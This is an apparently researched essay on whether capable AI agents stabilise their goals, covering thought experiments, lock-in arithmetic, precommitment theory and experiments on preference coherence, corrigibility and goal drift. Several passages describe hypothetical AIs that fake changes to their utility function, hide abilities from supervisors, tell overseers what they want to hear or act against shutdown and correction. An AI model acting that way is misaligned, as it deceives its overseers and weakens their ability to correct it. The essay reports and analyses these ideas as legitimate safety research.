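Miller and colleagues also tell a story in which an AGI that wants only paperclips learns that its programmers may switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared shutdown, and that they would probably foresee this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more clips this way than if they switched it off. Pretending to change would be even better by its original function, but the AGI judges that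 the programmers would probably catch the pretence.

Other agents know that an agent can benefit from pretending to change its utility function, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Even a real change might be temporary, because the agent could hide a program in its own code that later restores the old function. The changed agent would not want the old function restored, so it would search its own code for such programs.

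All these changes depend on the agent needing something from others. Miller and colleagues expect an AGI that is far more powerful than everyone around it to keep its utility function, because it doesn't need to worry about how others treat it. They conclude that an AGI's intelligence may influence which goal it ends up with, since a more intelligent agent sees more opportunities to gain from such changes.

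### Agreeing to a minus sign

As with Gandhi's pills, a series of useful changes can leave an agent with a utility function it would originally have refused. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To trust each other, both change their utility functions to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, and each expects this to produce more of its original favourite. They then unexpectedly meet a third AGI, which loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its utility function.

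Suppose that war would leave the allies with 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, while agreement would produce no paperclips and 400 thumbtacks. With half weight on each, war is worth 50 points and agreement 200, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser has now inverted its original goal. It chose both changes freely, and each was an improvement according to the utility function it had at the time. According to its original function, the second change reduced the outcome's value from 50 points to 0.

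It could have prevented this by adding a clause when it joined the alliance, forbidding any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. Miller and colleagues think an AGI might add such a clause every time it changes. But the clause would work only if the agent kept it through later changes. An agent's past utility functions can also give its allies reasons to worry. For example, a thumbtack maximiser won't much trust a partner that has only recently come to value thumbtacks and could easily stop at its next change.

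Competition could weaken an original goal further. Miller and colleagues consider a world in which many AGIs with the same technology compete for scarce resources, none of them coordinate to limit the competition, and any that falls slightly behind dies. Each AGI gives a share p of its utility function to influencing other agents and the remaining 1 − p to its other goals. If a higher p brings in more resources, the surviving AGIs will have p close to 1. A paperclip maximiser may accept this, because it will make more paperclips if it survives caring only slightly about them than if it keeps them as its only goal and dies.

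Miller and colleagues present this only as a possibility. They think the weight on paperclips would probably never reach zero, because the agent likely made its changes on the condition that they increase the expected number of paperclips. The AGIs would also keep more of their original goals if they could agree on a limit for p, but each would be tempted to cheat. An AGI that had promised to keep at least half its weight on paperclips could go below half and show the change only to a neighbour it wanted to win over.

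## Do capable agents make their own preferences stable?

Nostalgebraist objected that the usual argument for goal preservation doesn't explain how an agent came to have a fixed goal. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, replied that the argument can start with an agent whose goals keep changing. Such an agent would get more of what it currently wants if it kept wanting the same thing, so it already has a reason to stop the changes.

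The agent will reason like this whichever goal it has, so it will always favour stability, but the goal it wants to make permanent will be the one it has at the time. For example, the factory agent that wants product A on odd days and product B on even days would, on any morning, accept a change that made it want that day's product permanently. Bensinger's argument therefore implies that a capable agent's goal will become stable, but not which goal that will be. It may depend on which goal the agent happens to have when it learns how to make one permanent.

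### Alice and the werewolf

Bensinger gives the example of Alice, who turns into a werewolf with very different goals whenever the moon is full. Once human-Alice is strong enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf, cure herself, or brainwash her other self into sharing her aims. Bensinger compares an agent that changes over time to a group of agents who exist at the same time and fight over resources, where the strongest tends to seize control.

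Alice's two selves might instead agree to become a single new agent that maximises a compromise between their utility functions. Both may prefer this to repeatedly undoing each other's actions. Suppose in a 30-day month human-Alice spends 6 of her 29 days on chains and repairs, and the werewolf spends its one night breaking the chains. Human-Alice gets 23 days for her own aims and the werewolf gets none. A merged Alice who gave 28 days to the human's aims and 2 to the werewolf's would leave both better off.

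An easy, reliable cure would be even better for human-Alice than a compromise, because she would then have all 30 days. She has a reason to compromise only if the werewolf can make a cure difficult or undo it. The two selves never meet, so one has to rewrite Alice's preferences while the other is absent. A compromise is therefore most likely when neither self can defeat the other, and a takeover is more likely when one can.

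### How unstable goals might settle

According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky also usually assumes that goals start out unstable. An agent that rewrites itself, a training process, or something like evolution then makes them more stable, because steadier optimisation has more influence over the future.

In a passage that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky imagines researchers who only want their AI to obey orders safely. Its preferences are spread across neural networks that nobody can read, and parts of the system are modifying themselves. The researchers patch each kind of misbehaviour they notice, but they miss some that are harder to see. The AI learns what its supervisors want to hear, and later conceals some of its abilities. It ends up with a stable utility function that grew out of a criterion about a reward counter on a computer chip. By that function, the best use of matter might be a tiny molecule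 shaped roughly like a paperclip, though nobody told the AI to make paperclips.

Yudkowsky is describing how goals could become stable, and he admits that predicting the future is hard. Grace makes the weaker claim that incoherent agents face some pressure to become coherent. An agent may revise its own preferences to be more coherent, its makers or its training may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may have a competitive advantage.

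Shah's construction finds a utility function for any behaviour, but it doesn't remove this pressure, because the pressure depends on what happens inside the agent. Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple in it. One couple is happy to sit there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but the second is more likely to drive off eventually.

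She also describes an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. The program pays $2 more to add morning classes, then saves $1 by agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. The program might conceivably value this exact series of purchases. But if it wants a good gym and low costs, and weighs these goals differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change its preferences.

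But an agent can become coherent without its preferences becoming stable. Grace points out that an agent may value a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days without being incoherent, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. The pressure may instead come from its owner. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have saved $2 by buying the first one.

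Nobody knows how strong these pressures are. Grace notes that humans still aren't coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, but adds that computers have sometimes done quickly what took humans that long. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

### The price of lock-in

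Lock-in is an agent's act of making its present preferences permanent. We can use the model of doubling resources to calculate how much an agent would give up for it. An agent that waits 50 steps multiplies its resources by 32. If it has a 2% chance of losing its goal at each step, the probability that it keeps the goal for all 50 steps is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Judged by that goal, waiting is worth 32 × 0.36, or roughly 12 units for each unit the agent has now. If the agent first gives up a share f of its resources to lock in the goal, waiting is worth 32(1 − f) units. The two values are equal when f is about 0.64, so the agent would give up as much as 64% of its resources for lock-in.

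| Chance per step of losing the goal | Chance that the goal lasts 50 steps | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 22% |
| 2% | 36% | 64% |
| 5% | 8% | 92% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 97% |

As long as waiting without lock-in is better than spending at once, the growth of the resources doesn't affect the share of them the agent would give up for lock-in, because growth multiplies the value of waiting equally with or without it. When the chance of change is 10%, waiting without lock-in is worse than spending everything now for 1 unit, and the agent would give up all but 1/32 of its resources for lock-in.

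An agent whose preferences are already fairly stable gains much less from locking them in. If locking them in takes 10% of its resources, the agent won't do it unless the chance of its preferences changing is above about 0.2% per step. Incentives like this can therefore remove most of an agent's instability and still leave some.

The most an agent would give up for lock-in also depends on how much it values what its later goals would achieve. In the 2% case, the maximum is 64% if it sees no value in them. This falls to 32% if it values resources spent on a later goal half as much as resources spent on its present one, and to about 6% if it values them nine-tenths as much. An agent whose preferences drift gradually towards similar ones may therefore never find lock-in worthwhile.

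### Planners who expect to change their minds

Economists studied this problem in people before anyone applied it to AI. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1956) considered a person who plans how to use up a fixed stock over time and can revise the plan later. The person gives a future pleasure less weight the further away it is. Strotz proved that they will keep to their original plan only if this weight falls at a constant rate, so that the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Otherwise they will generally abandon the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens.

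Someone who doesn't foresee this keeps making plans and breaking them. Strotz called such a person a spendthrift, and economists now use the term "naive". A sophisticated planner, who does foresee it, can precommit by removing later options or arranging a penalty for choosing them. If that isn't possible, the planner can choose the best plan they will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning.

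Suppose someone has $150 to spend over three months. Spending x dollars in a month gives them √x units of satisfaction, and they always count the current month's satisfaction twice as much as any later month's.

| Planner | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precommits to the original plan | $100 | $25 | $25 |
| Naive | $100 | $40 | $10 |
| Consistent | $103.45 | $37.24 | $9.31 |

The naive planner also means to divide the last $50 equally, but when month 2 arrives they want four times as much for that month as for the next. The consistent planner expects this bad division and leaves slightly less money to be divided. Given their preferences in month 1, the consistent planner would pay up to $5 to precommit. The naive planner would pay nothing, because they think they will keep to the plan anyway.

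Strotz saw this willingness to pay in savings clubs with low rates of interest. He had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. He thought people don't precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also give something up to keep their options open. This uncertainty is a stronger reason not to fix a plan than not to fix a goal, since an agent with a permanent goal can still change its methods. But an agent that isn't sure what it wants also has a reason not to fix its goal.

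People can also behave consistently while their tastes keep changing. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* examines people who stick to a plan as their tastes change, which can make them less vulnerable to trades that guarantee a loss. An agent like this would avoid some of the problems caused by instability without making its preferences stable.

### The young Russian

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a more drastic precommitment in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her, and asks her to regard him as a different man if he loses his ideals. Years later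 he asks her to revoke the document, and she refuses.

The young man fixes what will happen to the land but does nothing to preserve his ideals, so his later self is free to want something else. An AI could do the same by giving resources to someone who shares its present goal, or by building a second system to pursue that goal. Bensinger's argument gives an agent a reason to secure what it now wants, but stabilising its own preferences is only one way to do that. If the AI builds a powerful second system, though, there will still be a strong optimiser with a fixed goal, even if the AI's own preferences change.

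Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects to Parfit's use of the case. Parfit holds that a promise binds only the self that made it, and that only the self who received it can release the person who made it. Beck replies that if one self can't bind another, the young Russian can't sign away land that his later self will inherit. The wife is also likely to have changed over twenty years, so her old promise may no longer bind her.

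The objection about the inheritance concerns what an agent's earlier and later selves owe each other, and it wouldn't stop an agent that could enforce its arrangement. But the change in the wife is also a practical problem, because whatever holds an agent to its old goal has to be more stable than the agent.

### Values that admit new values

Quintin Pope, who developed shard theory with Alex Turner, rejected the idea that an agent's existing values will always lead it to resist new ones. A learning system acquires values that suit the situations it has faced. In a new kind of situation, those values may give it little guidance, and adopting a new value can then serve the existing ones better.

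For example, someone with ordinary values such as honesty and kindness may not know which charity to support. They consider classical utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total well-being. It helps them choose a charity, but it also has implications for stealing and killing, which their old values already cover. They look for conflicts between the new value and the old ones, then modify the new value, restrict it to questions the old values don't cover, or reject it. They might end up with rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules rather than single acts. Pope thinks much of moral philosophy consists of this process, and expects any system that can acquire values to do something similar.

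On this account, an agent's preferences can keep changing as long as it meets situations its values don't cover, and greater capability may bring more such situations. The old values still influence each change, so the agent isn't indifferent to what it will want later. Pope also thinks reflection could lead sufficiently rational values to agree on a joint policy, which would make the system act as if it had one utility function. His disagreement with Bensinger may therefore be mostly about whether this process ever finishes.

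Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI with evolving preferences to want them to evolve in its own way. They argue this in online notes to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces part of these notes. A person may change their mind after hearing a moral argument, but they wouldn't want someone to replace their whole way of weighing such arguments. Another note, *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, acknowledges that humans consider arguments for changing even goals that seem final. An AI with evolving preferences might have a stable way of revising them while the preferences continued to change.

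### Where an agent settles

Some agents have no particular reason to stabilise. A satisficer accepts any option that scores above some threshold, rather than looking for the best one. Suppose a satisficer will accept any successor expected to make at least 50 paperclips. It could choose another satisficer that would make 60, a maximiser that would make 90, or an agent that loves baking and would make 55 to sell for flour. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls a satisficer reflectively consistent, because it approves of successors like itself, but not reflectively stable, because it may also approve of a maximiser.

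A satisficer could still become stable by accident. If it has a 10% chance of choosing a paperclip maximiser each time it replaces itself, it has an 88% chance of choosing one within 20 replacements. The maximiser will then normally choose only other paperclip maximisers. Stable designs can therefore become more common simply because agents that reach them keep them.

More than one design can be stable in this way, since a cake maximiser has as much reason to remain one as a paperclip maximiser does. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses that term for any property where an AI would choose to keep whichever version it has. Where an agent settles also depends on the drives it reflects on. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) suggests that an AI may have to resolve tensions between drives much stranger than human spite and harmony,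 so it may not settle where a wise human would.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Closest stable alternative preferences*, proposes studying which stable design an unstable agent would reach. He thinks agents that don't maximise expected utility face pressure to behave as if they did, and that this pressure grows with the number of related decisions they make. But their original preferences don't determine what they become. An agent might keep a record of its decisions to avoid losing out by contradicting them, then compress the record into a utility function when the record grew too long to consult. Limits on storage, computing power or planning time could each lead to a different result.

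Armstrong reports that satisficers could converge to almost any behaviour, and that an agent which nearly maximises a function u might come to maximise something else. He also suspects that some causes of instability, including social pressure and adversaries, have no tidy stable solution. Miller and colleagues' AGIs seem to face this kind of instability, because they change their utility functions in response to allies and threats.

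### Slow change by design

Designers might also want an agent whose preferences never become completely stable. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2024) expects AGI systems to have one drive to preserve their identity and another to grow into forms that their earlier versions couldn't understand. He doubts that unchangeable code would keep their goals stable, because the adaptable parts of a system would bypass it. He instead proposes metagoals, which are goals about how the agent's other goals may change.

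A goal-stability metagoal makes successive changes shrink. In the simplest case, each revision moves the agent's goals at most c times as far as the previous one, where c is less than 1. If c is 0.9 and the first revision moves them by 1 unit, all later revisions together can move them by at most 9 more, and the goals converge. Moderated goal evolution requires only that

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < k,

where G(t) is the agent's goals at time t, d is the distance between two sets of goals, N is a length of time and k is a limit. If k is 1, the goals could end up almost 1,000 units from where they started after 1,000 such periods. Like Gandhi with his pills, the agent could change beyond recognition without ever changing quickly.

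Goertzel suggests a hybrid agent that would let its goals evolve at a controlled pace when it could do so reliably, and hold them steady when it couldn't. If its goals had gone badly unsatisfied for a long time, it would accept a greater risk of rapid change. He gives only rough proof sketches, and thinks controlled goal evolution may generally be harder to achieve than stability.

The agent would also have to keep its metagoal. If it judged only by its present goals, it could often do better by dropping the metagoal and locking those goals in. It would keep the metagoal if it valued gradual change for its own sake, but then the metagoal would be a stable part of its preferences. Goertzel also considers metagoals that themselves change slowly, in which case nothing in the agent would have to be permanent.

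### What stabilisation needs

Bensinger's argument predicts an agent's behaviour only if the agent foresees that its preferences will change, can reliably prevent this, and cares now about what happens after the change. AI Impacts gives similar conditions for coherence pressure. The agent must detect the inconsistency in its preferences, face a large enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, respond to that risk by becoming coherent, and be able to alter its preferences.

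More capable agents should generally be better at foreseeing changes to their preferences. They may also be better at modifying themselves, but their complexity could make the results harder to check. If an attempt to lock in a goal has a 20% chance of destroying it instead, the most that an agent with a 2% chance of change per step would give up for the attempt falls from 64% to 54%. An agent with a 0.5% chance of change per step would refuse the attempt even if it had to give up nothing, if the chance of failure were above 22%.

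Attempts at self-improvement can also make an agent less stable. A commenter under Armstrong's post noted that a modification may have high expected utility despite some risk of changing the agent's preferences. For example, an upgrade that triples an agent's resources is worth accepting even with a 20% chance of losing its goal, since the expected resources devoted to that goal are still 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 times what they were. However, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026) argues that AI won't seek to improve itself. An agent that avoids self-modification because it can't trust the result may also leave its existing instability unrepaired.

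A capable agent doesn't necessarily care about the future after its preferences change. Even with perfect tools for preventing the change, the factory agent that cares only about today's output wouldn't use them, and a hedonistic agent might use them to give itself an easier goal.

Training and competition could produce stable agents even if the agents have no wish to be stable. Competition favours stability when changing goals wastes work, but an unstable agent that doesn't expect to change can gather money and computing power just as fast as a stable one. The winners of a long competition for resources could therefore include some agents that have made their goals stable and others that didn't foresee their goals changing.

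## What do experiments show about capability and stable preferences in AI systems?

Researchers can test some of these ideas on large language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. People often treat three different measurements as one and call it "coherence". Researchers can ask a model the same question many times and see how much its answers vary. They can ask it to choose between many pairs of outcomes and see whether its choices fit a single ranking. They can also give it an objective and check, many steps later, whether the model is still pursuing it.

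A system's preferences may look stable on one measure and unstable on another. If we restarted the chess-then-mapping agent on 1 March thirty times, it might play chess every time, and its choices in March might fit one ranking perfectly, but its objective would still change in April. By contrast, an agent that picks at random among equally good chess openings behaves very differently from run to run, even if its only objective is always to win.

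*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured variation between repeated answers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied consistency among stated preferences, and *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) studied changes of objective during a long task.

### Variation between repeated answers

*The Hot Mess of AI* grew out of a survey that its co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023. Four people drew up a list of 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions. Five others ranked the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed utility function would explain each entity's behaviour. The entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. These rankings were the opinions of a small group of researchers, who disagreed widely about which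 entities were coherent.

Hägele and colleagues replaced the opinions with a measurement. They collected at least 30 answers to each question from each model and split the model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and it approaches 1 if the average answer is nearly right but individual answers are scattered around it.

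The table shows this for a question whose right answer is A, using the Brier score, one of the paper's three scoring methods. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the right one across all the options.

| Answers in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A 15 times, B 15 times | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
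| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The model that is right nine times out of ten has the highest error-incoherence, because it has almost no bias left.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which they describe as frontier models at the time of the research in summer 2025. Developers have since released much stronger models. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems with automatic checks, and questions about AI safety. In one safety example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because its variance was among the highest, but it shows that a single answer about shutdown may reveal little.

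The researchers' most robust finding is that, in every setting, errors became more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The effect of model size was less clear. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

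Models may simply reason for longer on harder questions. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Differences between questions therefore can't fully explain the incoherence, but the result doesn't show that longer reasoning causes it. Perhaps a short plausible argument can reach only one or two of a question's answers, while a long one can reach any of them. The pattern would then come from the question rather than the model.

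When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped much more, since the variance of an average of E answers is 1/E that of a single answer. In the last row of the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02 and leave the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't take an action nine times and keep the average.

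### Models trained to optimise

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser started on the side of a four-dimensional bowl and took fixed-size steps towards the bottom. After training on 20,000 of its paths, the models took 2,048 steps of their own from each of 4,096 new starting points. Bias was the distance from the average end point to the bottom, and variance was the scatter of the end points.

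As models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. Scatter around the bottom of the bowl could mean that a model's target has changed, but it could equally mean that the model is a weak optimiser, by Flint's definition, with a fixed target. A forum post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the smallest models missed the bottom because they lacked the ability to reach it, so their bias isn't evidence about a capable system that aims at the wrong place.

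The post's main objection is to the word "incoherence", which here means the share of a model's error that comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, even though it hardly ever makes a mistake, while a rock would count as perfectly coherent. The share can also rise while the variance falls. If an old model has an error of 0.50, of which 0.25 is variance, and a new one has an error of 0.10, of which 0.08 is variance, error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, but the new model is far more consistent.

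The post also disputes the emphasis on cases where larger models were more incoherent, since in most experiments coherence improved with size or didn't change. For the Gemma3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of general-knowledge questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. In the comments, a member of the research team agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" and says that the effect of size depends on the experiment.

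Hägele and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. Systems that optimise one fixed quantity are a vanishingly small fraction of all systems that change over time, so we shouldn't expect one without considerable effort. The critical post replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English. Training doesn't pick systems at random, and AI companies put a lot of effort into making models pursue long tasks reliably.

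Even without these objections, the experiments would provide little evidence about what models want. Bias is defined by the distance from a right answer, so the experiments needed questions whose right answers were known. Hägele and colleagues point out that their tasks involved hardly any error in the training objective. They worry that where developers specify the objective badly, this error could dominate as models improve. A very capable model would then make the same unwanted choice every time.

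One commenter distinguished how well a system combines many steps into a long project from how well its parts fit together, two senses of coherence that people in this debate tend to mix up. A system may improve in the first sense while its parts fit together less well than they could. For example, a student who memorises a textbook's theorems can solve more problems than before, but may not see how the theorems connect to the other mathematics they know. The commenter thought Google was more coherent in the second sense when it had fewer than ten employees, although it is much more capable now.

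### Consistency among stated preferences

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which outcome in a pair they preferred. Each model had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

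They then looked for a utility function that would fit the choices. Their method gives each outcome x a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and predicts that the model will choose x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When a single set of means and variances predicts the choices well, including choices left out of the fitting, the model's preferences are close to one ranking.

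The fit improved as models became more capable, as measured by their scores on a general-knowledge test. In the largest models, preferences were circular in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss settled each comparison. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

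This agrees with the idea that capable agents face pressure to become coherent, but it doesn't show that the models were under any such pressure. A weak model may choose inconsistently because it misunderstands the descriptions, in which case understanding them better would be enough to make its choices more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable. They suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If each model had instead made permanent whatever goal it happened to have, there would be no particular reason for their utilities to become more alike.

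An agent whose choices are consistent at one time can still change its plans later. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other sums up to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which the value of money falls steeply over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. Strotz showed that someone who discounts the future like this will generally abandon their plans. For example, an agent might divide the value of a sum by 1 + 0.1n if it arrives in n months. It would prefer $1,080 in month 13 to $1,000 in month 12, since these are worth about $470 and $455 to it now. But when month 12 arrives, the $1,080 is worth only $982 to it, so it takes the $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues did not observe GPT-4o reversing a plan in this way, but its stated preferences imply that it would if it acted on them.

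### The corrigibility score

The same study measures corrigibility. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes in which a model preferred one to the other, and described a future in which its preference had reversed. They called the difference in utility between the two outcomes the severity of the reversal. They then asked the model to compare these futures with the other outcomes, and calculated the correlation between the severity of each reversal and the utility the model gave that future. A lower correlation means the model likes severe reversals less than mild ones, and the researchers count the model as less corrigible.

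The score fell as models became larger. We would expect this from agents that evaluate the future by their present utility function, since severe reversals lead to worse results by that function. Mazeika and colleagues say the finding doesn't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

A correlation also doesn't measure how highly a model ranks the reversals overall. A model could rank every reversal near the top of its 500 outcomes, with the severe ones just below the mild ones, and score close to −1. Another could rank them all near the bottom, in no particular order, and score about 0. The first would count as less corrigible, even though it favours the reversals far more than the second does.

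The test also doesn't cover everything that corrigibility involves. A model may dislike the thought of having different values and still accept a change from its authorised overseers, as the paperclip agent does if it values obedience highly enough.

### Problems with forced choices

Newer models still give consistent answers to this kind of question. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four areas, including countries and policies. On average, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and even the worst of the 28 fits predicted 88.9%. But when the paper used these rankings in experiments on behaviour, the models' stated preferences failed to work as incentives.

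Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their actions show. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the general principles they endorse with their decisions in concrete situations. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends partly on the researcher's method. So even if a model ranks 500 sentences consistently, it is risky to infer that it would act to bring about what the top ones describe.

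*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tried to avoid this problem by making models carry out the tasks they chose. It tested 20 models from ten providers and found that they all had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. This is better evidence that the models have preferences of some kind, though the choices concern the models' own work and not matters such as who governs a country.

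Forcing a model to choose can also create preferences it doesn't otherwise have. If it may answer only "A" or "B", it can't reply that it has no preference, or that it can't compare the options. Thornley's agent, which has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album, would have to name one. Its answers might split evenly, which would look like indifference unless the researchers also tried adding a dollar to the egg. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete, but a model could become decisive just because it has learned to obey the instruction to choose.

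Forced choices are still useful because developers train models to avoid giving opinions. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models' taste in films, notes that a choice between two options gets round this. It also warns that small changes, such as reversing the order of the options or negating a statement, can make answers less consistent. Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders, which removes the effect of a simple habit of choosing "A". But averaging over different wordings also hides any dependence on context. A model that always prefers x under one wording and y under another would look merely unsure.

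*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings predict a model's choices better than one does. Its tests vary the instructions, for instance by asking the model to judge jokes with or without first telling it to act as a professional comedian. If a model switches between rankings depending on the situation, its preferences are unstable across situations in the sense defined earlier, unless the situation is part of what it cares about. A model told to act as a comedian may be answering a different question rather than valuing the same thing differently.

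Asking models for prices causes similar problems. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether models' answers fit a single dollar value for each item, and found that the results depend on the form of the question and on the model. The paper adds that people are inconsistent about prices too, so a fair comparison would test whether models are any less consistent than the people whose judgements they stand in for.

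### Change of objective during a long task

In the studies of stated preferences, each question usually starts a new conversation with the same model. The model's weights don't change between conversations, so it would be surprising if its average answers did. During a long task, however, a model also responds to everything that has happened so far, and its objective may change as that history grows.

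Arike and colleagues tested whether models keep to an assigned goal by having them manage a portfolio for an imaginary investment firm. Each model was given one goal, such as maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that pressed it towards the opposite goal but never ordered it to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of the budget that the model put into suitable stocks fell below the share it chose without pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

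All four models drifted substantially when the instructions simply stated the goal of maximising profits. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had drift scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. When the assigned goal was to minimise emissions, the models drifted much less, with scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Explicitly ordering the models to pursue only the assigned goal greatly reduced drift in every case.

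It isn't clear that these models' terminal preferences changed. A portfolio manager who gets repeated emails from worried stakeholders may decide that the firm wants something else, which would be a change of belief about the task. The models may also have preferred low emissions from the start and returned to that preference when the emails gave them a reason. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference between the two goals came from such preferences or from the wording of the messages. They found that messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be. In that case, a stable preference for being helpful could cause a model to change its objective.

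In another test, the models had to pursue profits for a time as a means of reducing emissions later, then notice when to switch. The test checked whether an instrumental goal would become permanent. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (small pieces of text), though in the hardest version it sometimes failed to sell a few of the stocks it already held. All the models were more likely to keep unsuitable stocks than to buy new ones.

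To see what caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. Drift rose when they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings, which suggests that models tend to copy patterns in their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. But if it is right, the models drifted because they failed to change their behaviour when the task required it, which is almost the opposite of having an objective that keeps changing.

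### Newer agents and inherited drift

The four models in that study date from 2024. Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare later models because it was already too easy for the best of the four. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading simulation with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 steps of pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed essentially no drift.

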